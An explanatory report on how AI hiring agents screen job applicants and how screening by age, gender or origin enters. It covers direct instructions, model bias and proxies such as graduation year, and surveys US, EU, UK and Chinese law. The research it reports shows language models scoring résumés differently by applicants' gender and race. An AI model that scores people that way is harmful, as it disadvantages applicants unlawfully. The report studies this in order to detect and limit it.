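# Limits on screening by age, gender and origin in AI hiring agents, and what human final decisions correct

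## How AI hiring agents screen applicants and where limits can be placed

A hiring agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of recruitment, such as searching for candidates, scoring résumés, messaging people or rejecting them, with little prompting at each step. Many agents run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can read a résumé and write an assessment of it. Recruitment software has filtered applications by keyword for decades. An agent also links the steps, so that it scores the candidates it finds and then invites or rejects them based on their scores, without a recruiter having to start each step.

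Employment law in many countries forbids employers to select people by protected characteristics such as age, sex and ethnic or national origin. To keep agents from doing so, vendors and lawmakers usually combine limits on the criteria an agent may use with a human final decision, in which a reviewer sees the agent's recommendations and decides who advances or gets the job. MyCareersFuture, a Singapore government jobs site, tells employers that AI can help with screening and shortlisting, "but final decisions should always rest with people". How much a reviewer can correct depends on which applicants the reviewer sees.

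AI hiring agents are already widely used. LinkedIn reported on 1 October 2026 that over 20,000 companies were using its agentic hiring tools, a year after it made them generally available. This is LinkedIn's own count of its customers, and it excludes the much larger number of employers who use AI for single tasks.

### From job brief to offer

Suppose a 52-year-old woman who studied in Kraków applies for a payroll job in Leeds. The screening starts before she has heard of the job, when the employer briefs the agent. Workable sells applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers collect and process applications. *Meet Workable Agent*, by Cronyn, one of its product marketers, describes how the company's agent builds a brief. The recruiter answers questions in a chat about responsibilities, certificates, travel and so on, and the agent turns the answers into a profile of the ideal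 candidate. The recruiter marks criteria as must-haves, nice-to-haves or disqualifiers, and the agent writes the job description and application form to match. According to HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* (2025), LinkedIn's agent, Hiring Assistant, instead starts from an existing job description, extracts the must-haves and nice-to-haves, and narrows them down with the recruiter in ordinary language.

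Candidates may then apply themselves, or the agent may find them. Workable's agent searches over 400 million profiles, keeps searching in the background, and screens each person before their name appears in the recruiter's list. An application form can also contain knockout questions, where one wrong answer disqualifies the applicant.

The software next parses the résumé, breaking its free text into fields for name, employers, dates, degrees and languages. The system then holds a first name, a Polish university and a graduation year as data, whether or not the payroll job requires any of them.

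Then the agent compares the candidate with the brief. Workable's product assigns each criterion one of five statuses (met, partially met, not met, disqualifying, unknown) and gives the candidate a score out of 100 with a written explanation. The basic version covers seven categories of criteria, while the paid agent covers fourteen, including location, work authorization and pay expectations.

Such scores can be less reliable than they look. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, by setting up ten identical job listings and applying to each with the same CV under a different test candidate. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Generic CVs written by ChatGPT also scored higher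 than the human-written originals, although they lacked the names of employers and universities. Two products are a small sample, and this variation is not in itself bias against any group, but it means an applicant can pass a cut-off score on one submission and miss it on the next.

The agent then sorts applicants by score. In Cronyn's words, "Strong candidates auto-advance. Poor fits get auto-disqualified with a reason attached." HR Tech Feed's *Workable Launches Agentic AI Features* reports that recruiters set the threshold for advancing and can override a decision or pause the agent. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in which an applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before a human recruiter can review the application.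 *Algorithms in the hiring room* (James and Capper, 2026) mentions a university student who had applied for over 100 jobs and received a rejection less than two minutes after applying for one.

Applicants who pass screening may also be interviewed by AI. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes a project in which PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment outsourcing firm, randomly assigned over 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter made every final hiring decision. People generally still decide who gets an offer. Workable's agent stops at a shortlist ready for interviews, and RippleHire, another vendor, writes of its own product in *AI that carries the work. People who carry the decision* that recruiters choose "who advances and who gets the offer".

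### Which applicants no person sees

People act mostly at the start, when they write the brief, and at the end, when they choose among the remaining candidates. The regulator ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers tended to automate the early stages, which have the most applicants. According to ICO's *Key findings*, efficiency and human involvement conflict most when employers reject unsuccessful candidates.

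A hiring process can reject applicants without review even when a person enters every decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who works from a list coloured green, amber and red. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person reviewed other applicants in the same hiring round.

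The employers in the ICO's exercise volunteered to talk, and the regulator stresses that the exercise was not an audit or investigation. Its findings cannot be used to estimate a national rate. Employers with careless practices were probably less likely to volunteer.

People whom the agent's search never finds are even harder to trace. They did not apply, so they receive no rejection they could contest. LinkedIn reports that recruiters who use Hiring Assistant find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles. This saves recruiters work, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice whom the agent keeps passing over.

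### Three ways age, gender or origin can enter

A recruiter can directly tell an AI hiring agent to screen by age. If the recruiter types "under 35" into the brief for a payroll job, an agent that follows the instruction will exclude a 52-year-old applicant. The recruiter can also enter the instruction in a search box, a chat or a list of disqualifiers, and it leaves text that an auditor could find later.

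A model can also react to a characteristic that nobody mentioned. Suppose the agent gives the payroll résumé 74 points under a man's first name and 69 under a woman's, with every other word the same. The agent's instructions would not reveal this reaction, and although the agent may attach a written reason to the score, nothing guarantees that the reason will mention the name. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) covers an audit study in *PNAS* that found gender bias in language models accumulating from the writing of the CV to preselection, with effects on ratings and salary recommendations. Applicants use language models too, and if the model that drafts a woman's CV understates her qualifications, she is at a disadvantage before the employer's agent processes it.

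A protected characteristic can also enter through a proxy, a permitted piece of information that reveals it. If the payroll brief lists "native English" as a must-have, that criterion doesn't mention origin but still excludes most people who grew up in Poland. It is stated openly and looks like an ordinary job requirement, which it sometimes is.

Age, gender and origin can each affect screening in any of these ways. A graduation year is a proxy for age, and a recruiter can ask for men or for people under 35.

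### Where a limit can sit

A guardrail is any technical measure meant to stop a hiring agent from selecting by a protected characteristic. The usual technical measures, and the human decision that employers set beside them, act at different points in the process:

- Refusing or blocking a criterion: the software offers no filter for age or sex, or declines a typed instruction to use one.
- De-identification: the software removes names, dates and other identifying details from the résumé before anyone judges it.
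- Instructions in the prompt: the vendor adds a standing text to the model's input, telling it to disregard protected characteristics.
- Changes inside the model: engineers retrain the model, or alter its internal calculations, so that the characteristic has less influence on the score.
- Monitoring of outcomes: the employer or the vendor regularly compares how applicants from different groups fare at each step.
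- Human final decision: the agent only recommends, and a reviewer advances or rejects.

Blocking a criterion can stop a recruiter from filtering for "under 35", but it doesn't prevent a model from scoring applicants differently because of their first names. De-identification removes the name but may leave in place a language requirement that acts as a proxy for origin. Monitoring can detect an effect from any source, but only after it has affected real applicants, and someone must know each applicant's age, sex or origin to compare the groups. An employer who withholds that information from the agent must still hold or estimate it elsewhere. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO asks employers to test regularly for biased outputs, to question developers about their own tests when buying a tool, and to consider monthly reviews.

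Vendors mostly promise to keep certain data out of the AI's inputs. Cronyn lists age, gender and nationality as "excluded from all AI processing by design". RippleHire states that gender, age, ethnicity, religion and marital status "are not inputs to matching or ranking". TreceBits' *LinkedIn lanza en español Hiring Assistant, su agente de IA* (2026), which covers the product's Spanish launch in September, reports that LinkedIn offers no search filters for demographic characteristics "such as" gender, race or disability, and restricts discriminatory instructions. The restrictions are needed because a recruiter who cannot filter by a characteristic can still ask for it in a written instruction. The examples do not include age, so it is unclear whether LinkedIn treats it the same way.

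None of these promises comes with a test result. Cronyn does not explain whether the exclusion covers a first name or a graduation year in the text of a résumé. Workable's matching categories include languages, location, work authorization and experience level, all of which have legitimate uses in hiring but can also carry information about origin or age. Cronyn also writes that the agent never models a "successful hire" from past data, which is a sensible precaution against copying an employer's old habits, but says elsewhere on the same page that Workable's AI was trained on data from over two million hires. Both statements can be true if the hiring data serves some other purpose, but a buyer would want to ask how it is used.

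Vendors handle rejection differently. Workable's agent can disqualify applicants automatically, subject to the customer's settings. At RippleHire, advancing or rejecting someone is "an action taken by a named user", and the system logs each time a recruiter overrides it. This rule makes a named person responsible for each rejection but does not set how long that person must spend on the application, so the manager with the red list would comply with it. *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), published on the trade site Onrec, makes a more demanding proposal that reviewers compare the shortlist with a sample of the applications the system did not select. Without such a sample, a reviewer cannot discover a good candidate whom the agent left out.

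### Measuring who gets through

Discrimination law has two basic concepts, which match the entry routes described above fairly well. Disparate treatment, roughly what European law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The "under 35" instruction is a plain case. Disparate impact, roughly indirect discrimination in Europe, means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. An example is requiring native English for a job that does not need it. A model's unprompted reaction to a woman's name is harder to classify, since the model may treat her worse because of her sex even though nobody at the company intended it.

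Analysts look for disparate impact by comparing groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given step, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact but not proof, because the employer may have a good justification and because the ratio is unstable when groups are small. With ten applicants in each group, a single person can move the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6.

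Suppose 300 people apply for payroll jobs at a large employer. The agent makes a shortlist, and a reviewer then decides whom to invite.

| Step | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 200 | 100 | |
| Agent shortlists | 60 (30%) | 18 (18%) | 0.6 |
| Reviewer invites, from the shortlist | 20 (33%) | 6 (33%) | 1.0 |
| Invited, out of all applicants | 20 (10%) | 6 (6%) | 0.6 |

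The agent's step has an impact ratio of 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. The reviewer then treats both age groups alike, but the overall ratio stays at 0.6 because the selection rates of successive steps multiply. Small gaps compound for the same reason. Three steps with an impact ratio of 0.9 against the same group each pass the rule, but their combined ratio is 0.73, which fails.

To bring the overall ratio to 0.8, the reviewer in the example would have to invite 8 of the 18 older people on the shortlist while still inviting 20 of the 60 younger ones. Full parity would require inviting 10 of the 18, or 56% of the older people on the shortlist against 33% of the younger ones. A reviewer who works only from the shortlist could reach that figure by chance, because the older people on it happen to be stronger, or by deliberately favouring applicants for their age. The other remedy is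 to read the applications of the 82 older people whom the agent left out.

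## What the law forbids in screening by age, gender and origin

Countries differ on whether a reviewer may favour older applicants to close a gap like the one in the payroll example, and on whether the recruiter could lawfully have asked for people under 35. Employment statutes usually list the characteristics that employers may not select by, then allow exceptions. These exceptions are much wider for age than for sex or ethnic origin.

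### United States federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects majority and minority groups equally, so a hiring agent that prefers women is as unlawful as one that prefers men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts may not hold plaintiffs from majority groups to a higher standard.

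The main exception is the bona fide occupational qualification. An employer may require a particular religion, sex or national origin where that is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Race is not included, so no job justifies selecting by race. Courts read the exception narrowly. The Supreme Court accepted it in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) for male guards in Alabama's violent men's prisons, and rejected it in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), where a battery maker had kept fertile women out of jobs that involved lead.

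The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects only people aged 40 and over. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not stop an employer from favouring an older worker over a younger one. A recruiter who types "under 35" therefore normally breaks federal age law, while one who types "over 50" does not. State law can change this. New York's, for example, protects everyone aged 18 and over. The federal act also has an occupational exception, and the government itself sets age limits for some jobs, such as for airline pilots, who must stop at 65.

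Under Title VII, national origin does not include citizenship. When a Texas manufacturer refused to hire a lawfully resident Mexican because she was not a US citizen, the Supreme Court found no violation (*Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing*, 1973). A separate immigration statute now protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from being refused a job because of their citizenship, but it does not protect people on temporary work visas.

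All of this concerns disparate treatment, but Title VII also covers disparate impact, and its text has set out how to prove such a claim since 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Isolating a particular practice is hard when an agent links searching, scoring and rejecting, but the statute lets a court treat a process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

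Since *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), disparate-impact claims can also be based on age, but employers have an easier defence because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts disagree about whether job applicants, as well as employees, can bring these claims.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Three EU directives require member states to write protections against discrimination into national law. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex. All three prohibit direct and indirect discrimination, but they allow an employer to require a characteristic if it is a genuine and determining requirement of the job.

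The EU allows much more differential treatment by age. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets member states permit such treatment if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy goal. The article's examples include special conditions to help young or older people into work, minimum ages, and a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires or the need for a reasonable period of service before retirement. EU law has no such clause for sex or ethnic origin. But the directive protects the young as well as the old, so a 24-year-old rejected as too young has a possible claim that US federal law would not give her.

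A filter that enforces a maximum age of 30 can be lawful for one public employer and unlawful for another under the same EU directive. In *Wolf* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that limit for recruits to Frankfurt's fire service, on evidence that few people over 45 could do the most demanding work. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police in Oviedo, whose duties were less physically demanding.

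Directive 2000/43 expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. Separate rules on free movement of workers protect citizens of EU states, so an employer in Lyon cannot refuse a Pole for being Polish. A Brazilian whom the same employer refuses for lacking EU citizenship must rely on national law or on rules for particular groups of migrants.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 differs on this point because it defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. If the employer in Leeds restricts the payroll job to British nationals, the woman from Kraków has a claim for direct race discrimination, unless another law requires the restriction. The employer may still check that she has the right to work. The Act follows the European pattern on age. It protects every age group, but it allows an employer to justify even direct age discrimination as a proportionate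 means of achieving a legitimate aim. It does not offer that defence for direct discrimination by sex or race.

### China

China's Employment Promotion Law, in force since 2008, forbids discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief. The list ends with a word equivalent to "and so on" but does not mention age. Employers in China have long advertised for people under 35. The national civil service examination also excluded most applicants over 35 until the round announced in October 2025, which raised the general limit to 38.

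The law allows employers to refuse women because of their sex only for kinds of work that the state has listed as unsuitable for them. It also directs employers to give appropriate preference to members of ethnic minorities, which would be unlawful in the United States.

Origin within China matters as much in practice. Every citizen has a household registration, or *hukou*, which ties them to a locality and to rural or urban status. The law forbids discriminatory restrictions on rural workers seeking jobs in cities, although local governments have still reserved some public posts for people registered in the area. Courts have also applied the law's open-ended wording to regional origin. In 2019 a hotel in Zhejiang rejected an applicant, Yan Jialin, and gave the reason as "Henan person", after her home province. The Hangzhou Internet Court awarded her 10,000 yuan, and in 2022 the Supreme People's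 Court made the judgment a guiding case, which lower courts should consult in similar disputes.

### Why one blocklist cannot fit everywhere

A vendor that sells one product in all of these places might build a blocklist, a fixed list of criteria that the software refuses to apply. The laws it would have to match look like this:

| | Age | Sex | Ethnic origin | Nationality or citizenship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
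| US federal law | Protects people of 40 and over; favouring older people is lawful | Barred, with a narrow job exception | Barred; exception for national origin, none for race | Separate statute protects some groups |
| EU directives | Protects all ages, with wide justification | Barred, with a narrow job exception | Barred, with a narrow job exception | Outside the race directive; free-movement rules protect EU citizens |
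| UK | Protects all ages; employer can justify direct discrimination | Barred, with a narrow job exception | Barred, with a narrow job exception | Counts as race |
| China | Not named in the statute | Barred, except for work the state lists | Barred, but minorities receive preference | Separate work-permit rules |

A list of forbidden criteria based on US federal law would allow an "over 50" filter in London, where the employer would need a justification, and would not cover a person's province. The vendor could apply the strictest rule for each characteristic worldwide. That is safer for most office jobs, and it may be what the vendors' blanket promises about age and gender mean in practice, but it would refuse some lawful requests. Examples are a women's refuge that needs a female counsellor and a European government's training scheme for people under 25. To handle these cases, the software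 needs the country, the job and the legal ground, and for age it may need evidence found only in the employer's files, and someone still has to make a legal judgement about the particular post.

### State rules written for software

Three US states have tried to regulate the tools more directly. California's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations, effective October 2025, to make clear that the state's existing ban on discrimination covers automated-decision systems, including tools that only assist a human decision. The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence, including how recent and thorough the testing was and what the employer did about the results. An employer that has never compared its selection rates therefore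 has less evidence to offer in a California court.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which AI Law Tracker, a site that follows state legislation, lists as in effect since 1 January 2026. Under the amended act, employers may not use AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Housing in many American cities remains segregated by race, so a preference for applicants from certain districts can work much like a preference by race. The statute doesn't ban zip codes altogether. An employer who uses one to estimate a commute can argue that it isn't a proxy, and whether that argument succeeds probably depends on how the tool uses the zip code and whom it excludes.

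Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the remaining duties cover transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, and apply when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. The ban on selecting applicants by age, sex or origin comes instead from the state's general anti-discrimination statute.

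The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit against the earlier Act. Later events suggest that the state intends to start on time. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the implementing rules on 19 November. A day later, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions.

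Early enforcement may be light, because the attorney general's office has announced that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind the office and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Applicants face the same uncertainty, since disparate impact from a hiring agent is seldom intentional.

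### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While some states extended their rules, the federal government moved to reduce enforcement of its own. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The National Association of Realtors, whose members face similar claims over housing, says it instructs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing every law that includes disparate-impact liability. The order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules of this kind.

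The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and the age statute, followed in September. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) describes an internal memo that told staff to close, with limited exceptions, all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination. Those workers would get letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. A delivery driver named Cross had alleged that Amazon's quotas hit women harder because drivers had to forgo bathroom breaks. She fought the EEOC's closure policy after the agency had spent more than a year on her charge. Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* reports the outcome as a win for the agency.

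The loss of a federal investigator matters a lot in AI cases because a rejected applicant sees only her own result. To show disparate impact, she needs the results of hundreds of other applicants, which the employer or vendor holds. A federal investigation could have obtained them before any lawsuit. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC's strategic plan still names AI in recruitment as a priority, but that the executive order makes it difficult to pursue cases over technology that discriminates unintentionally.

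On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so pushed employers to decide by race. Under the opinion, Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job-related, and it accepts any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. An employer could argue that a ranking model deserves the same presumption. Very few scoring tools would then fail the opinion's test, because a vendor can nearly always give a plausible business reason for a score.

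According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the agencies that enforce equal employment law object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* and leaves out how the majority in that case reconciled the two kinds of claim. The criticism has some force, because the opinion acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided the constitutional question, and its proposed business-necessity test is much easier to meet than the statute's wording suggests. Still, the court recently narrowed a comparable rule in voting law, on which the opinion draws, so the opinion may correctly predict how the court would rule.

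For now the opinion has limited legal effect because it is not a court ruling or an amendment. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, notes that it binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law survive. The opinion also excludes age, reasoning that the Constitution does not treat it as a suspect classification.

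The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. The White House was reviewing the plan in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines tell employers how to prove that a test with an adverse impact is valid. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that withdrawing them would remove a familiar standard but leave the liability in place. Employers who stop comparing selection rates across groups would take a risk in federal cases as well. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the statistics that used to support a disparate-impact claim can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues.

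### When correcting the outcome is itself discrimination

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an AI agent's scores count as such a test, an employer that finds its agent shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men may not correct the gap by raising women's scores or lowering their cut-off. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a language model's score counts, but a separate cut-off for women would be disparate treatment in any case.

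In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam unlawfully, because doing so was disparate treatment of those who had passed. White candidates had done better than others, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap alone is not enough. There must also be evidence that the test was not job-related or that the employer had refused an equally good alternative.

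The majority gave employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. For hiring agents, this favours testing and changing a model before it scores real applicants over adjusting a shortlist afterwards. The two stages are harder to separate for software than for a written exam, because vendors continually update models and use one version's results to develop the next. The Office of Legal Counsel would restrict employers further. In its view, even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an engineer who retrains a model to shrink a gap between ethnic groups could create liability, but one who removes a criterion because it predicts nothing would not.

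The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026. Employers can no longer defend deliberate preferences by citing good-faith reliance on the guidelines, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Two older Supreme Court decisions that allowed limited voluntary affirmative action programmes still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026).

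In the payroll example, inviting extra older people from the shortlist to close the gap would be lawful under the federal statute, but the same correction between men and women would be unlawful.

European law permits positive action within limits that the Court of Justice set mostly in cases about women. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule from Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. *Abrahamsson* (2000) ruled out preferring a candidate with clearly lower qualifications. An agent that adds five points to every woman's score would fail under *Kalanke* because the preference is automatic, and often under *Abrahamsson* because it can put a woman ahead of a clearly better-qualified man. The UK's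 Equality Act likewise allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates, and only if the employer has no policy of applying it automatically. A human reviewer could still use such a preference when comparing two close candidates, but that cannot repair a shortlist from which most of the women are already missing.

### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

To compare selection rates, an employer needs data on which group each candidate belongs to. EU data protection law makes this difficult for ethnic origin, which is one of the "special categories" of personal data that organisations may not normally process. Age and sex are not special categories, so an employer can test for differences by age or sex under the ordinary rules.

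The EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment systems as high-risk, originally made an exception only for providers, the companies that develop the systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception in July 2026 with a new Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers, which in hiring are the employers, because bias can also arise from how they use a system. An employer could, for instance, compare how often its agent shortlists applicants of different ethnic origins after a recruiter adds a language requirement.

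The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data, limit its re-use, control and document who has access, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. It must also record why no alternative would work. No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, that last condition makes it hard for an employer to share its records with the vendor or an outside auditor, who may be the only people able to run the test.

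Critics still think the exception is too wide. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of the original proposal but warned against lowering the protection of personal data. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists sensitive data among the safeguards that the final text weakens or complicates. Their worry is reasonable, since a file of applicants' ethnic origins is dangerous if it leaks or if someone uses it to select candidates.

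For employers, Article 4a is only a permission. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for bias, though the Omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027 for recruitment systems. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for deployers, so an employer can choose not to collect the data needed to check how its agent treats applicants of different origins.

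## Why removing a characteristic does not remove its effect

A hiring agent can select by age, sex or origin even when the employer holds no record of them, if the remaining information predicts the missing characteristic. Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that leaving these details out prevents such selection. As *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains it, a decision system counts as fair if demographic details do not enter the data or the predictions, so leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés might satisfy it. Vendors who promise to keep age and gender out of the AI's inputs rely on this idea, and employers that hold no such records may believe it too.

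A little algebra shows why. Write A for the applicant's group, X for the features the agent may use, and f(X) for the score. Then:

average score of group a = Σ f(x) · P(X = x | A = a), summed over all values x

The characteristic A does not appear in f, but the second factor depends on it, so the groups' average scores can differ if their features differ. The averages can still be equal if the agent gives no weight to the features that separate the groups, or if several differences offset each other. The argument shows only that leaving A out does not guarantee equal average scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make the same point about their model, in which the scoring rule uses a person's features but not their group.

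### Graduation year and experience

Suppose 100 people under 40 and 100 people aged 40 and over apply for a payroll job. Ninety of the younger applicants and ten of the older ones, who took their degrees late, graduated in 2010 or later. The agent never sees a date of birth. It gives 80 points to anyone who graduated in 2010 or later and 60 to everyone else, regardless of age. With a cut-off of 70, 90 younger and 10 older applicants pass, so the older group's pass rate is 0.11 times the younger group's, a figure known as the impact ratio.

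An agent could learn this preference from an employer's past decisions. If recruiters used to turn older people down, graduation year will help a model predict whom they advanced. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied how such faults in training data combine. Using seven datasets, none of which recorded hiring decisions, they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones, and varied how well other features predicted group membership. Then they measured discrimination on unaltered test data. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, but biased outcomes could do far more when other features strongly predicted group membership. If the same holds in hiring, adding more older people to the training data will not help much as long as the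 records show recruiters rejecting them.

An employer could delete the graduation year from a résumé, but the start date of the applicant's first job would still suggest her age. Ceccon and colleagues call this a redundant encoding, because other features carry the same information. Researchers have measured how much de-identified résumés still reveal, but the argument holds as long as they reveal anything about the deleted characteristic.

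Length of experience is harder to give up, because someone who has run a payroll for eight years probably does it better than a beginner. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a compromise between keeping such a feature and deleting it. Sharma, who works for the US lending company Upstart, writes about credit, where the length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal their age. The proposed test identifies the range of values in which one group is most concentrated. Suppose 70 of the older payroll applicants and 2 of the younger ones have at least 20 years of experience. That range is 35 times as common among the older applicants. If the agent instead treats everyone with ten years or more alike, and 85 older and 35 younger applicants fall into that category, the ratio drops to 2.4, and the agent can still tell a beginner from an experienced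 clerk.

Sharma sets the limit on this ratio rather than on the group's share of the people in a range, because a limit on the share would miss proxies for small groups. A minimum share of 95%, for example, requires a ratio of 19 if the group makes up half of all applicants, and about 614 if it makes up 3%. The method checks one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal age only in combination. It also needs a table of features, whereas a language model used in hiring may read the whole résumé as text.

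### Direct effects, job-relevant features and proxies

A gap in scores can mix a reaction to the characteristic itself with the effects of job-relevant features and of irrelevant ones. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separate these with counterfactuals. Take sex as the characteristic, and let W stand for the résumé features that sex may influence. Write S(man, W of a woman) for the average score that applicants would get as men if they kept the features they would have had as women. Then:

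- Total effect = S(man, W of a man) − S(woman, W of a woman)
- Direct effect = S(man, W of a woman) − S(woman, W of a woman)
- Indirect effect = S(man, W of a man) − S(man, W of a woman)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Yu and colleagues divide the indirect effect between job-relevant features (education level and years of experience) and proxies (name and US state of residence). The result can depend on whether they change the experience or the name first, so they average the two orders.

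The parts of a total effect can cancel out. Suppose older payroll applicants gain 6 points through their experience, lose 4 through their graduation year, and lose another 2 because the model reacts to their age in some other way. The total effect is zero, so an auditor who compares average scores finds no difference, even though the agent penalises people for their age in two ways.

Yu and colleagues tested eight models on 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They built the résumés from US population data so that names, education and experience varied together realistically. They then estimated the effects of gender and race in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and characteristic. In 80 of these combinations, the résumé had no photo and did not state the characteristic, yet 49 of the 80 showed a direct effect. Across all 120, the direct and indirect effects cancelled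 out in 6. The gap came only from job-relevant features in another 6, only from proxies in 6 more, and from both in 53.

The 49 cases are odd, because a model that sees only a résumé can react to an applicant's sex only through something in the résumé, and the study already counts the name as a proxy. "Direct" must here mean the part of the effect that the recorded features don't explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer the characteristic from names or education and then use that inference. Their method also merges variables with many possible values into broader categories, and if it does this to names, some of a name's influence could be counted as a direct effect. The models, which include GPT-4o mini, are now old, the résumés describe people aged 18 to 44, and the study did not test age discrimination.

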